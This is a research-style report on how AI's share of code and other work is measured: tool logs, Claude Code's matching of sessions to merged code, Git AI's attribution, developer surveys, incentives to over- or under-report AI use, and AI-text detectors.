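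Suppose the engineer needs a function that reads dates from a file. The engineer accepts 90 lines from an agent, finds that they are faulty, and accepts a 60-line replacement. A fault remains, so the engineer accepts 40 lines of temporary logging to find it. The engineer then learns that an existing library does the job and accepts 10 lines that call it. The log records 200 accepted lines, but the engineer deletes all except the last 10 before the merge.

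Colleagues merge 90 hand-written lines in the same week, so AI wrote 10 of the 100 merged lines, or 10%. Dividing the 200 accepted lines by the 100 merged lines would give 200%, which is obviously wrong. If the colleagues merged every line they typed, dividing accepted lines by accepted plus typed lines would give 200 / 290, or 69%. This is also far from 10%, but the error is harder to notice because 69% is a plausible share.

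People delete their own typing too, so the size of the error depends on how much of each kind of text survives. If a is the AI share of the text that people accept or type, and fractions s and h of the AI and human text survive until the merge, then

AI share of merged text = s × a / (s × a + h × (1 − a)).

If AI produces 70% of the text entered (a), and 40% of AI text (s) and 80% of human text (h) survive until merge, the AI share of merged text is about 54%. It stays at 70% only if AI and human text survive at the same rate. Google's formula doesn't correct for survival. It measures how text enters the editor, which is reasonable for a completion tool but less informative about the finished codebase.

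Vendors do not always make this distinction clear. Anthropic's *Claude Code usage analytics* describes accepted lines as "the actual code your team incorporates into their work", but Anthropic says in its technical documentation that the metric does not track later deletions.

Tools can also define "accepted" broadly. In JetBrains editors, an agent's changes count as accepted unless the user rolls them back or discards them. JetBrains lists only button clicks as ways to do this, so lines a user deletes by hand presumably stay in the total. For code completion, accepting part of a suggested line counts as one accepted line.

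### Matching sessions to merged code

Claude Code's contribution metrics start with merged code and look for its origin in the tool's session records. Anthropic offers them to organizations on its Team and Enterprise plans that connect a GitHub account. After someone merges a pull request, the procedure is as follows:

1. The system extracts the lines that the pull request added.
2. It excludes files that are probably machine-generated, such as lock files and build output. It also excludes test fixtures, such as mock data, and lines of more than 1,000 characters.
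3. It finds Claude Code sessions that edited matching files between 21 days before the merge and 2 days after it.
4. It normalizes the text by trimming spaces at the ends of lines, reducing repeated spaces to one, standardizing quotation marks and converting everything to lower case.
5. It compares the added lines with Claude Code's output, using several matching strategies. Lines that a developer has changed by more than 20% get no credit.

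Normalization prevents a change in indentation or quotation marks from hiding a match. Anthropic does not describe the matching strategies or explain how it calculates the 20%.

The rules can remove a lot of AI code from the count. Suppose a pull request adds 150 lines. The system excludes 40 in a lock file and 10 that are blank or contain only brackets. Of the other 100, a person wrote 30 and Claude Code wrote 70. The developer substantially rewrote 8 of Claude Code's lines, and another 12 came from a session 30 days before the merge.

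| Measure | Lines | Share of the 100 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted | 70 | 70% |
| AI-authored | 62 | 62% |
| Credited to Claude Code | 50 | 50% |

The time limit would exclude more code from a team that leaves pull requests open for a month than from one that merges every day. If the slower team started merging sooner, its measured share could rise for that reason alone.

Matching errors can also raise the share. A common line such as `return result` may appear both in Claude Code's output and in a person's work on the same file, and it is impossible to tell from the text alone which one the programmer merged. If an agent moves a human-written function to another file, its lines are new in the pull request and also appear in the agent's output, so the system might credit them to the agent. The time window also includes sessions that began after the merge. These sessions cannot have written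 the merged code, but if one reproduced a person's lines, those lines could match.

Anthropic says it counts only lines and pull requests where it has high confidence in Claude Code's involvement, and calls the metrics deliberately conservative. That is plausible for lines, because many rules exclude them from the count. The share of pull requests is less clearly conservative as a measure of authorship, because one matched line is enough for a pull request to be counted.

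The metrics omit Claude Code work done through Anthropic's developer console or third-party integrations, work in repositories on GitHub's self-hosted product, and work by organizations with an agreement that Anthropic retains none of their data. Console customers get only the count of accepted lines, so they cannot get a matched share from Anthropic's dashboard.

### Anthropic's figure for its own code

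Anthropic also reports that, as of May 2026, Claude had authored more than 80% of the code that the company merged. The share had been in the low single digits before Claude Code launched in February 2025.

According to a footnote, the figure may be too low for two reasons. The remaining 20% includes lines by Claude that Anthropic's attribution system missed, and it also includes auto-generated code and other material that no person wrote by hand.

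For example, suppose the system attributes 80 of every 100 merged lines to Claude, and conventional software generated 8 of the other 20. Claude's share of the lines written by either Claude or a person would be 80 / 92, or 87%. If the system had also missed 5 of Claude's lines, the share would be 85 / 92, or 92%. Anthropic does not publish the numbers needed for either adjustment.

The footnote mentions only errors that lower the share. The 80% is a lower bound on AI-authored code if little human-written code is wrongly attributed to Claude, but Anthropic gives no evidence that this is so. It also doesn't say whether its internal system follows the same rules as its customer dashboard, or how it counts code that Claude drafted and a person reworked. Measuring the share in lines also gives more weight to whichever author writes longer code. Anthropic calls lines an imperfect measure when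 it reports an eightfold rise in the code each engineer merges.

### Recording authorship during editing

Git AI, an open-source extension to Git, tries to avoid matching text afterward by recording who made each change as it happens. Its creator had wanted to know how much of their own code was AI-generated. Cursor's and Claude Code's dashboards counted inserted lines, but according to Git AI's version 1.0 release announcement, those totals were never close to the number of added lines shown on GitHub.

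The extension depends on hooks, commands that a coding agent runs automatically at set moments. Just before the agent edits a file, a hook records a checkpoint, which is a local snapshot of the changes so far. Git AI attributes any changes since the previous checkpoint to a human. Just after the edit, another hook records a second checkpoint, and Git AI attributes the changes made since the first to the agent.

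Suppose a programmer writes lines 1 to 10 of a file, an agent adds lines 11 to 30, and the programmer then corrects line 15. The checkpoints attribute lines 1 to 10 and line 15 to the programmer, and the other 19 lines to the agent. When the programmer commits the file, Git AI combines the checkpoints into a list of line ranges and stores it in a Git note attached to the commit. The note identifies the agent session behind each range, so work from several sessions can be labelled separately within one commit.

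A line's number changes when people add code above it. To find out later who wrote a line, Git AI uses Git's "blame" command to find the commit that last changed the line and the line's number in that commit. It then looks up that number in the commit's note. If the note lists an agent as the line's author, Git AI displays the agent's name. Otherwise, it displays the human author's name.

Rewriting a project's history would normally break these links. In a rebase, Git replays a series of commits on top of newer code, which creates new commits with new identifiers and leaves the notes attached to the old ones. Version 1.0 saved the AI labels from the original branch, then went through the new commits in order and wrote a new note for each. When someone squashes several commits on their own machine, Git AI merges the commits' notes into one, so the squashed commit can still show which lines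 an agent wrote, whereas a trailer would apply to the whole commit.

Git AI says its current version finishes updating the notes 5 to 100 milliseconds after such an operation. It rejects heuristics, or rules of thumb, for "detecting" AI code, because agents report exactly what they wrote. But it says that during a rebase it also matches text that someone reordered, split or altered while resolving a conflict. That requires some rule for deciding when altered text is still the same text, so the method does not avoid such judgements entirely.

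Git AI's *Track AI code from prompt to production* says that attribution "survives every git operation", but the tool's documentation lists exceptions. Git AI does not preserve attribution when someone renames a file with `git mv` or runs a command that rewrites a repository's history in bulk. When an agent works across several repositories, Git AI can attribute code the agent writes through shell commands only if the agent runs each command inside the right repository.

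The most common failure could come from the merge button on a website such as GitHub. The site creates the squashed or rebased commit on its own servers, where the programmer's local extension is not running. An older Git AI page, *Compatibility and Limitations*, told users to repair the record by hand after such a merge. Git AI now offers automated repairs through its paid service or a script that the project runs on its server. A company that installs the extension on every laptop but does not set up these repairs could lose the labels when code enters the shared codebase.

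Large teams can also run into conflicts when developers update their notes at the same time, because all the notes go to the same place in the repository. Git AI recommends its hosted store for teams with hundreds of developers.

When Git AI loses a label, the line appears to be human-written, so these failures lower the measured AI share. The design can also overstate that share. If a person types in a file while an agent is editing it, a comparison of snapshots might attribute the typing to the agent. If an agent runs a shell command that copies a human-written file or starts a conventional code generator, Git AI could label the resulting lines as the agent's.

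### How the methods handle difficult cases

The table compares the three approaches in four common situations. Tools differ, so the entries for accepted suggestions describe typical logs.

| Situation | Accepted suggestions | Claude Code's matching | Git AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text pasted from a chat | Usually missed | Missed unless it matches a Claude Code session | Counted as human |
| Several AI tools | Each log covers its own tools | Counts only Claude Code's work | Separates the agents it supports |
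| Personal accounts | Depends on the tool | Missed | Counted if the extension is installed |
| Later human rewriting | Full credit remains | No credit after a change of more than 20% | Edited lines count as human |

Text pasted from an AI chat tends to lower the measured AI share under every method. Git AI counts a paste between agent runs as a human change. Once Git AI has labelled code, however, version 1.0 keeps the label if a programmer copies that code elsewhere in the project.

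Using several AI tools can make the combined AI total too high even when each log is correct. Suppose one agent writes 100 lines and another vendor's agent rewrites all of them before the merge. Each vendor records 100 lines, so a company that adds the logs counts 200 AI lines instead of 100. Claude Code's matching avoids the double count, but if Claude Code wrote the discarded version, its share of the merged lines is zero, and a manager could mistake those lines for human work.

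JetBrains reduces this problem by covering three agents inside its editors, its own Junie, Anthropic's Claude Agent and OpenAI's Codex. Git AI supports more than a dozen agents. An agent without Git AI's hooks leaves no AI checkpoint, so its code would count as human-written until someone adds support for that agent.

Personal accounts have a large effect on Claude Code's figures. Anthropic's metrics cover only users in the organization's own account, and it offers no usage analytics for individual Pro or Max plans. If an employee writes code with a private subscription and merges it into the company's repository, the metrics have no session to match it to, but the code can still count toward the total, which lowers the measured AI share. JetBrains counts Claude Agent and Codex use under any login, but only inside its own tools. Git AI is an extension that runs on the programmer's machine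 without a login, so code from a home computer that lacks it would be unlabelled.

When people rewrite AI-generated code, logs can overstate or understate the AI share. A log of accepted suggestions overstates it by counting a suggestion in full even if the programmer later replaces every word. Git AI attributes lines that a person edits between agent runs to that person, apparently however small the edit. Correcting one letter in a 60-character line could therefore move the whole line from AI to human, while Claude Code's 20% rule would leave it with the AI. Changes made by automatic formatters don't affect Git AI's attribution.

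These gaps also make the figures easy to manipulate. An employee who wants to look like a heavy AI user can accept large suggestions and then delete them. Claude Code's matched metrics are harder to inflate this way because only merged code counts, though an employee could still inflate them by asking the agent to move or lightly rewrite existing code. An employee who wants to hide AI use can paste from a private chat, which none of the three methods detects unless the pasted text matches a logged session.

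### Vendors as judges of their own tools

None of the vendors discussed here (Google, GitHub, JetBrains, Anthropic and Git AI) appears to have published an error rate for its AI share, and their documentation gives neither recall nor a false positive rate. Anthropic says its metrics are an underestimate, which is a reasonable inference from the rules but not a measured result. Git AI promises "the most accurate, explicit attribution possible" but reports no test against code of known origin. Vendors could run such a test, or check their logs against a random sample of merged code.

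Even without error rates, the likely direction of error can be inferred for some of these tools. Claude Code's matching and Git AI both count unrecognized AI code as someone else's work, so they will often understate the AI-assisted share of an organization's code. Their figures are not guaranteed lower bounds, however, because both can also credit an agent with human code that it moved. Counts of accepted lines may have large errors in both directions and give no bound on the AI share of merged code.

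Vendors also have a commercial interest in the results. Anthropic recommends that customers use its contribution metrics to demonstrate return on investment. In September 2026 OpenAI hired the founders of Git AI to help demonstrate return on investment for Codex, according to Four Signals' *Same mission, bigger stage* (2026). OpenAI now owns the Git AI extension, which many teams use to compare Codex with other coding agents. Outsiders can inspect the extension's open-source code for favouritism, but they would need test data to learn how often it mislabels lines from each agent.

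Google also used its measure as a product target. Tabachnyk and colleagues tried to increase the AI share of characters while keeping the acceptance rate steady, so that the tool would not gain use by annoying programmers with poor suggestions. Better caching raised the AI share by a relative 41%. Programmers did accept the additional suggestions, but the increase came from the tool's design and doesn't show how much of the accepted text was still there when the code was merged.

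A vendor's figure can be too low even when the vendor has an interest in a high one. Claude Code's metrics, for example, leave out code from rival tools, which makes AI's total contribution look smaller. For customers, the more serious problem is that each vendor chooses its own counting rules and can change them. GitHub warns that its definitions may change as Copilot develops and that customers should expect small shifts in the data. If a company replaced Copilot with Claude Code, its counting rules would change too, so the company could not tell from the two dashboards whether AI was writing more of its code.

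## Surveys, company statements and reasons to misreport

Surveys can pick up AI use that tool logs miss, such as code pasted from a private chat, because workers report it themselves. They also work for prose and other output that leaves no version history. But each answer is an estimate from memory, and the respondent may have a reason to overstate or understate it.

### What a survey average measures

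Most surveys ask developers for a percentage without specifying a unit. A developer who had an agent write a 500-line test file, then spent two days writing a 20-line fix, could honestly answer 96% if measuring by lines or close to 0% if measuring by effort.

A second problem is that averaging the answers gives every respondent the same weight. Suppose one developer produces 9,000 lines, 90% of them by AI, and nine others produce 1,000 lines each, 20% of them by AI. The average answer is 27%, but AI wrote 9,900 of the 18,000 lines, or 55%. Real teams are probably less lopsided, but the average is still likely to understate AI's share. In *AI-assisted engineering*, Reock (2026) reports that daily AI users merge a median of 2.4 pull requests a week, compared with 1.6 for monthly users. Reock is deputy technology chief at DX, which sells tools for measuring engineering teams.

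### Three surveys of developers

Sonar, which sells software for checking code, asked developers in October 2025 what percentage of the code they committed or contributed was "generated or significantly assisted by AI tools". Its *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) gives an average answer of 42%. Everyone in the sample had used AI at work in the past year, and some managed developers instead of writing code. The report also gives 6% for 2023 and 65% for 2027, which appear to be what the same people remembered and predicted.

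DX asks developers how much of their merged code AI wrote, not counting code with major human rewrites. The average was 22% in late 2025 (DX, 2025) and 27.4% in the following report, announced in *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%* (DX, 2026). Reock's *State of AI Impact in Engineering* gives a newer figure of 52.7% for the second quarter of 2026.

JetBrains asked over 15,000 professional developers to divide the code they had produced for work in the previous month into three categories. On average, they said agents had fully generated 47% of it (*How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?*, 2026).

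| Source | What the percentage covers | Period | Sample | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar | Code that AI generated or significantly assisted | October 2025 | 979 AI users | 42% |
| DX | Merged code that AI wrote | Late 2025 | 266 companies | 22% |
| Reock | Merged code that AI wrote | October 2025 to February 2026 | Nearly 500 companies | 27.4% |
| JetBrains | Code that agents fully generated | May to July 2026 | Over 15,000 developers | 47% |
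| Reock | AI-authored code, method unclear | April to June 2026 | Over 500 organizations | 52.7% |

Sonar's 42% and DX's 22% come from roughly the same months. Sonar excluded developers who don't use AI, but that explains little of the difference. About 90% of the developers in DX's data used AI at the time, so even if those users produced all the AI-authored code, their average would be only about 24%. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from Sonar's inclusion of "significantly assisted" code, though the two companies also sampled different people.

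JetBrains' respondents said that, on average, agents generated 47% of their code, and that they wrote 38% with some AI assistance and 27% without any. These averages add up to 112%. Scaled down to total 100%, they become 42%, 34% and 24%. The same answers therefore give an AI share of 42% if only fully generated code counts and 76% if AI-assisted code counts too.

The total exceeds 100% partly because respondents chose from ranges, which JetBrains converted to midpoints. A developer whose true split was 95%, 4% and 1% would have chosen "81%–99%" once and "1%–20%" twice. JetBrains would have recorded 90%, 10.5% and 10.5%, which add up to 111%. Other splits would add up to less than 100%. Some answers were impossible, but JetBrains discarded them only if the lowest values in the chosen ranges added up to more than 150% or the highest values added up to less than 80%. It would have kept a respondent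 who claimed at least 81% in one category and at least 41% in another.

DX's jump to 52.7% is hard to interpret. The second-quarter report also raised the earlier figures, from 27.4% to 34% for the first quarter and from 22% to 24% for the quarter before. DX had said that it would introduce an automatic measure and compare it with the survey, but the new report doesn't make clear which method produced the AI share. It groups the share with data from tool logs but lists it under neither survey measures nor automatic ones. If DX changed its method, part of the rise from 27.4% is not growth in AI use. Even from the revised 34%, the share rose by almost 19 percentage points in one quarter.

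People often lose the precise wording of a result when they repeat it. In a web summary, Sonar (2026) says that AI "accounts for 42% of committed code", without mentioning code that AI only assisted.

Other surveys use broader questions. *Survey Questions*, from the software delivery research programme DORA, includes an item on the percentage of "your team's work" that AI has supported over three months. Respondents have to estimate their colleagues' AI use as well as their own, and "work" can include meetings and planning. A 60% answer to this question would therefore mean something very different from a 60% answer to DX's.

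Even within one company, small differences between forms can prevent a comparison. In *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use*, Verì (2026) analysed 98 interviews at a software firm where staff rated how often they used AI on a scale from 0 to 5. On ten teams' forms, 5 meant "Most working days". On the eleventh team's form it meant "More times / Days", presumably several times a day. The share scoring 4 or 5 was 55.4% on the ten standard forms and 93.9% on the other. The stricter label should have lowered that team's scores, so its members may have used AI more, but the data can't separate the effect of the team from that of the form. That team supplied a third of the interviews and raised the company-wide figure to 68.4%. The share of frequent users also depends on the cut-off. On the standard forms, it is 69.2% if a score of 3 is enough and 46.2% if only a 5 counts.

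### Self-reports against records

DX can compare developers' answers with logs from their AI tools. Developers with no recorded AI use still said that AI wrote 22.3% of their merged code. Reock says this confirms that staff use personal accounts, which fits Sonar's finding that 35% of developers use AI coding tools that way.

The answers may also be rough guesses. Developers whose logs showed only monthly use reported that 24.5% of their merged code came from AI, compared with 30.8% for daily users. Someone who opens an AI tool once a month is unlikely to get a quarter of their merged code from it. Either the logs missed most of these developers' AI use, or many of them gave a figure that sounded normal.

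*Evolving with AI* (2026) compared editor logs with survey answers and found changes in daily work that developers didn't always notice. For example, AI users typed and deleted significantly more than non-users. A developer who doesn't notice how much text they delete will find it hard to estimate how much of the AI's text survived.

The most detailed comparison comes from paid online research, where workers answer questionnaires and do short tasks. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,500 workers on the platform Prolific. When asked directly, 11.3% said they had used AI to help complete a study.

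Most of the sample answered through a list experiment, which hides individual answers. Respondents report only how many statements on a list are true of them. One group sees three harmless statements, and the other sees the same three plus a sensitive one. If the first group averages 1.20 true statements and the second 1.34, about 14% of the second group must have counted the sensitive statement. Sehgal and colleagues estimated 14.2%, with a 95% interval from 9.7% to 18.7%, so the result did not differ significantly from the direct answer.

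The researchers then matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 other workers with the times of their Prolific submissions, and used a language model to judge whether ChatGPT had contributed to the answers. ChatGPT had contributed at least once for 68.4% of these workers. They all used ChatGPT at least weekly, so the figure is too high for Prolific as a whole. But about 63% of the surveyed workers used ChatGPT weekly too. If 68.4% of that group had used it on a study, then at least 43% of all surveyed workers had, about four times the share who reported doing so.

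Shame alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large, because the list experiment should have removed most of its effect. Workers may have forgotten a single use among hundreds of studies, or thought the question was about regular use. Only 13.5% of the observed workers had AI help on at least 2% of their submissions, which is close to the survey figures. The 68.4% may also be too high. The language model and a human checker disagreed on 12 of 100 sampled submissions, and a single submission wrongly labeled as AI-assisted is enough to count a worker as an AI user.

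The same records show why the number of people who use AI is a poor guide to its share of output. ChatGPT contributed to only 7,100 of 712,930 submissions (1%), and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of those 7,100. The 1% excludes submissions made only with other chatbots, which three-quarters of these workers also used.

### Under-reporting and stigma

Students seem more reluctant than Prolific workers to admit using AI. Ling, Kale and Imas surveyed 338 university students for *Underreporting of AI use* (2024). About 60% said they used AI, but the students estimated that about 90% of their peers did. The two figures should roughly agree if everyone answered honestly and knew their peers' habits, because the students and their peers belong to the same population.

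Ling, Kale and Imas attribute the gap to social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that others will approve of. They showed the result to a second group of students, who mostly attributed it to shame and fear of seeming incompetent, according to the University of Chicago.

The gap doesn't show how many students lied, because nobody knows the true rate of AI use. If 90% of students used AI, a third of the users denied it. If 70% did, one user in seven denied it and the students overestimated their peers' use. KQED points out that students may be both underreporting their own use and overestimating that of their peers. Students notice classmates who talk about AI and may assume that the quiet ones use it too. The second group's explanations are plausible, but those students were also guessing at other people's motives.

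### METR's trial and its sequels

A 2025 trial by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, is the best-known evidence that developers misjudge how AI affects their speed. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% interval 2% to 39%), according to a February update by METR (2026). The developers overestimated how much time AI saved them by about 40 percentage points, so they believed it had made them roughly a fifth faster.

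The slowdown was measured with tools from early 2025. METR began a second trial that August, and its raw results suggest a speedup. Tasks with AI took 18% less time for ten developers from the first trial (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for 47 new ones (15% less to 9% more). METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. Others couldn't say how long a task had taken, since they worked on something else while an agent ran.

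Self-reports have meanwhile become more optimistic. In a survey of 349 technical workers that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast. When asked how much AI increased the value of their work, respondents gave lower estimates, with medians of 1.4 to 2 times. Workers may be using AI for tasks that would not otherwise have been worth doing, such as building a dashboard for data they could have read in a table. METR looked closely at seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

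METR's respondents had to imagine how their work would have gone without AI. A question about AI's share of code is easier because it concerns something that happened, so the 40-point error isn't a good guide to the error in surveys of AI share. But it does show that using a tool, even over many tasks, doesn't guarantee a sound estimate.

### Figures without a method

Executives often give figures with less supporting evidence than a survey provides. In April 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in a public conversation with Meta's Mark Zuckerberg that "maybe 20%, 30%" of the code in the company's repositories, and in some of its projects, was probably written by software. He did not give a unit of measurement or a method. "Written by software" could also include the output of conventional code generators.

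The meaning of Nadella's figure also depends on whether he counted all the code in the repositories or only new code. If a company has 100 million lines and adds 10 million in a year, 30% of them written by AI, then AI wrote 3 million of 110 million lines, or under 3% of the total. Microsoft's repositories hold decades of work from before language models, so Nadella most likely meant new code. Without a stated method, though, his figure can't be compared with Google's or Anthropic's measured shares.

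People can also apply a figure from one population to another. Press articles often repeat that AI generates 41% of all code. Dubach, on a personal blog, traces this to Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, who took a GitHub figure for the share of code that Copilot users accepted and applied it to all code, including code by people who had never used Copilot.

Customer-service claims usually depend on what "handled" means. In February 2024 the payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer-service chats in its first month. The statement specifies a unit, the chat, but not how many chats the assistant passed on to a person. Chats that customers abandoned could also count as handled.

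The shopping app Nate is an extreme case, if the charges are true. In April 2025 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with securities fraud and wire fraud. According to the office's *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, Saniger told investors that AI completed purchases on other companies' websites without human help, except in unusual cases. Prosecutors allege that the automation rate was "effectively zero percent" and that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre made the purchases by hand. *Evolution of AI washing enforcement*, by the law firm White & Case, says the indictment also mentions workers in Romania.

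Saniger raised more than $40 million, partly on the strength of these statements. Nate allegedly had a dashboard that showed its real automation rate, but Saniger restricted access to it and called the data a trade secret, so investors could not independently check the claim. Saniger pleaded not guilty in December 2025 (MLex, *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges*, 2025).

### Who gains from a high figure

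The most obvious motive is money from investors, as in Nate's case. Companies that sell AI tools also gain from high figures, because customers may conclude that their competitors have already switched. Survey publishers have products to sell too. Sonar argues that AI-generated code has created a "verification bottleneck", and it sells software for verifying code. This may help explain why the summary dropped the word "assisted", though it doesn't make the 42% figure false.

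Employees have a reason to exaggerate their AI use when managers track it. Weeks writes in *Inside tokenmaxxing* that Meta made "AI-driven impact" a formal part of performance evaluations, and that Accenture reportedly expected staff seeking promotion to show that they used AI. Futurism, citing the Financial Times, reported that Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week and ranked staff by the tokens they consumed. Some responded by running the company's internal AI tool on trivial tasks, as Fortune (2026) also reported. Employees call this practice "tokenmaxxing".

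Gergely collected similar accounts from Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers. One tool at Salesforce showed engineers the minimum they were expected to spend, which one week was $100 on Claude Code and $70 on Cursor. Some met it by asking the AI tools for products unrelated to their jobs. Meta employees used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days while an internal leaderboard ranked the heaviest users. Meta removed the leaderboard after press coverage.

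A Microsoft engineer told Gergely that the company's dashboards tracked the percentage of code written by AI as well as tokens, and described three ways of inflating the numbers, which affect measures of AI share differently. Asking AI about something already in the documentation uses tokens but adds no code. Having it build a feature that the engineer intends to throw away raises a count of accepted lines but not the AI share of merged code. The engineer also used the agent for work that would have been much faster by hand. If people merge that code, AI has written more of the codebase, so even a perfect measure would rise. In that case the target has changed how people work, and the higher share is weak evidence of how useful the AI is.

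### Who gains from a low figure

People who are banned from using AI, such as contributors to projects that refuse AI code, have the opposite incentive, to hide it. Sehgal and colleagues confirmed 61 submissions in which workers consulted ChatGPT even though the study's instructions, visible in the chat itself, prohibited AI. Researchers decided whether to pay for 60 of these and approved them all. The workers lost nothing by keeping quiet and might have lost their pay if they had admitted using ChatGPT. The records can't prove that they copied its answers into their submissions.

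People who don't know whether AI is allowed also have a reason to play down their use, especially in a live interview with a colleague. The interviews at the firm that Verì studied were of this kind, and 59 of the 65 people who answered a question on AI policy either knew of no policy or were unclear about its details.

Companies may want a low figure for legal reasons. US copyright law recognizes only human authors, so a company that says AI wrote nearly all of its code could find it harder to stop a competitor from copying it. After a costly failure, a customer's lawyers could quote a high AI share as evidence of careless work. These motives are plausible, but the documented cases of hiding AI use mostly involve individuals.

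The same person can have reasons both to overstate and to understate their AI use. An engineer might inflate it on a manager's dashboard but delete signs of it from a patch for an outside project. The direction of the error therefore depends on who is asking and what they will do with the answer, so no single factor can correct self-reported shares.

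## Detectors that judge a single text or piece of code

Because a detector judges only the content, it needs no cooperation from the worker, the employer or the vendor of the AI tool, and it can cover output that has no marks or logs. Its accuracy depends heavily on the material. Epoch AI, a research organization, tested the commercial detector GPTZero on 495 human-written passages, and the detector flagged none as AI-generated. *Droid* (Orel, Paul and colleagues, 2025) tested an earlier version of GPTZero on human-written code, and the detector flagged 47% of the samples.

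### What detectors compute

The simplest detectors measure style. For code, they might measure the number of blank lines, the length of variable names and how deeply instructions are nested. A statistical model then learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each measure.

Other detectors measure how predictable an item is to a language model, which assigns a probability to each token given the tokens before it. If the probabilities of n tokens are p₁ to pₙ, then

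perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n).

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. It is 2 if every token had a probability of one half, and 10 if every token had a probability of one tenth. Language models tend to choose likely tokens, so low perplexity suggests that AI wrote the text. GPTZero also uses "burstiness", which is how much predictability varies across the text. DetectGPT, a research method, makes small changes to a text and measures how far its probability falls. Patterson, Wang and Faulkner (2026) explain in *HybridCodeAuthorship* that the fall tends to be larger for AI text.

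Predictability is a weak clue in code because the rules of a programming language determine many of the tokens, whether a person or a model is writing. *From Tokens to Files* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested six predictability measures on code from recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. With the threshold set so that 1% of human files were wrongly marked as AI-generated, average recall was below 1% for all six measures, no better than marking files at random.

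Trained classifiers start from a neural network that has already learned from large amounts of text or code. Developers then train it on examples labelled human or AI until it can tell them apart. Pangram and Originality.ai, two commercial detectors for prose, work this way. A classifier can pick up any difference between the two groups, including irrelevant ones. For *AI Code in the Wild* (2025), Wang, Yu and colleagues built a test set from human code written between 2008 and 2010 and AI code written for 165 invented tasks. Web and application code made up 56% of the AI half and 26% of the human half. A detector could do well on this test partly by recognizing old code or the type of project.

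A fourth method has a language model rewrite the item and measures how much changes. If AI wrote the original, the rewrite tends to stay closer to it, because the original already resembles the model's own output. Ye and colleagues developed a detector of this type for code in 2024. It has to run a language model for every item, and it should work best when that model writes in a similar style to the model that wrote the code.

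General-purpose chatbots are a poor substitute for these detectors. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) used the small model GPT-5 Nano as a baseline. It flagged as AI-generated 46.7% of research abstracts published between 2013 and 2015, years before ChatGPT.

### One classifier from start to finish

In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) built a classifier to detect AI-written Python functions. They wanted pairs of human and AI functions that did the same job, so that the classifier could not succeed just by recognizing the topic.

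The classifier's training data started with 4,000 human-written functions. Some came from GitHub code written in 2018, before capable coding models existed, and the rest from two collections of programming problems with human solutions. One language model described each function in English, including its input and output, and a second model wrote a new function from that description alone. If the original added tax to a list of prices, the description would state that task but leave out the programmer's variable names, comments and layout. The second model had to supply its own, and the classifier learns to recognize those choices.

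The classifier is based on GraphCodeBERT, a neural network trained on code. GraphCodeBERT converts a function into a list of numbers that reflects its tokens, its comments and the way data passes between its variables. Daniotti and colleagues added a final layer that converts those numbers into a score for "human" and a score for "AI". They trained the whole network on 80% of the examples and evaluated it on the other 20%. The network processes at most 512 tokens, so the end of a longer function doesn't affect the scores.

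The result was an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.964, meaning that a randomly chosen AI function gets a higher "AI" score than a randomly chosen human function 96.4% of the time. Guessing would give 0.5. The AUC doesn't show how many human functions the classifier mislabels as AI, because that depends on the score threshold. Recall can also change a lot when AUC changes little. When Xu and colleagues removed comments from the code that their own detector scored, its AUC fell only from 0.837 to 0.802, but its recall at a 1% false positive rate fell from 47.1% to 21.4%.

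The 0.964 may be slightly high, since Daniotti and colleagues kept the version of the classifier that did best on the evaluation examples. A bigger limitation is that the AI code came from older models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini), each writing complete functions from descriptions. That suits the study, which estimated AI shares up to the end of 2024 and corrected for the classifier's errors. It also helps that the study counted only functions in which a commit had changed more than 80% of the lines, which leaves out many small AI edits. But the score is not evidence that the classifier would recognize code from the agents of 2026.

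### Unedited prose

Jabarian and Imas (*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, 2025) and Karr and colleagues both tested Pangram and GPTZero, but they reached almost opposite conclusions about whether prose detectors are good enough to use. Much of the disagreement comes from the texts they chose.

Jabarian and Imas took 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, novels, reviews and résumés, and had four language models write a counterpart to each. At a threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the human passages as AI and missed 1.3% to 2.7% of the AI passages, depending on the model. GPTZero flagged 0.7% of the human passages and missed 0.3% to 2.9% of the AI ones. Originality.ai rarely flagged human work but missed 37% of the passages by Claude Opus 4. An open-source detector trained on the output of GPT-2, a 2019 model, flagged 95% of the human passages. With differences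 this large, readers can infer little about one detector from another's results.

Epoch AI repeated this kind of test with newer models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and the detectors available in June 2026. The models wrote once from a prompt of a few words and once imitating a particular author.

| Detector | Human text marked as AI | AI text missed, plain prompt | AI text missed, imitation | AI text missed, scientific imitation |
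|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 0.7% | 11% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | 0.3% | 18% | 29% |

The first two columns of results are strong evidence that the best detectors can recognize AI prose that nobody has edited or disguised. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found the same in a smaller test, where Pangram and GPTZero flagged every text from recent models as AI-generated and none of the 200 human texts.

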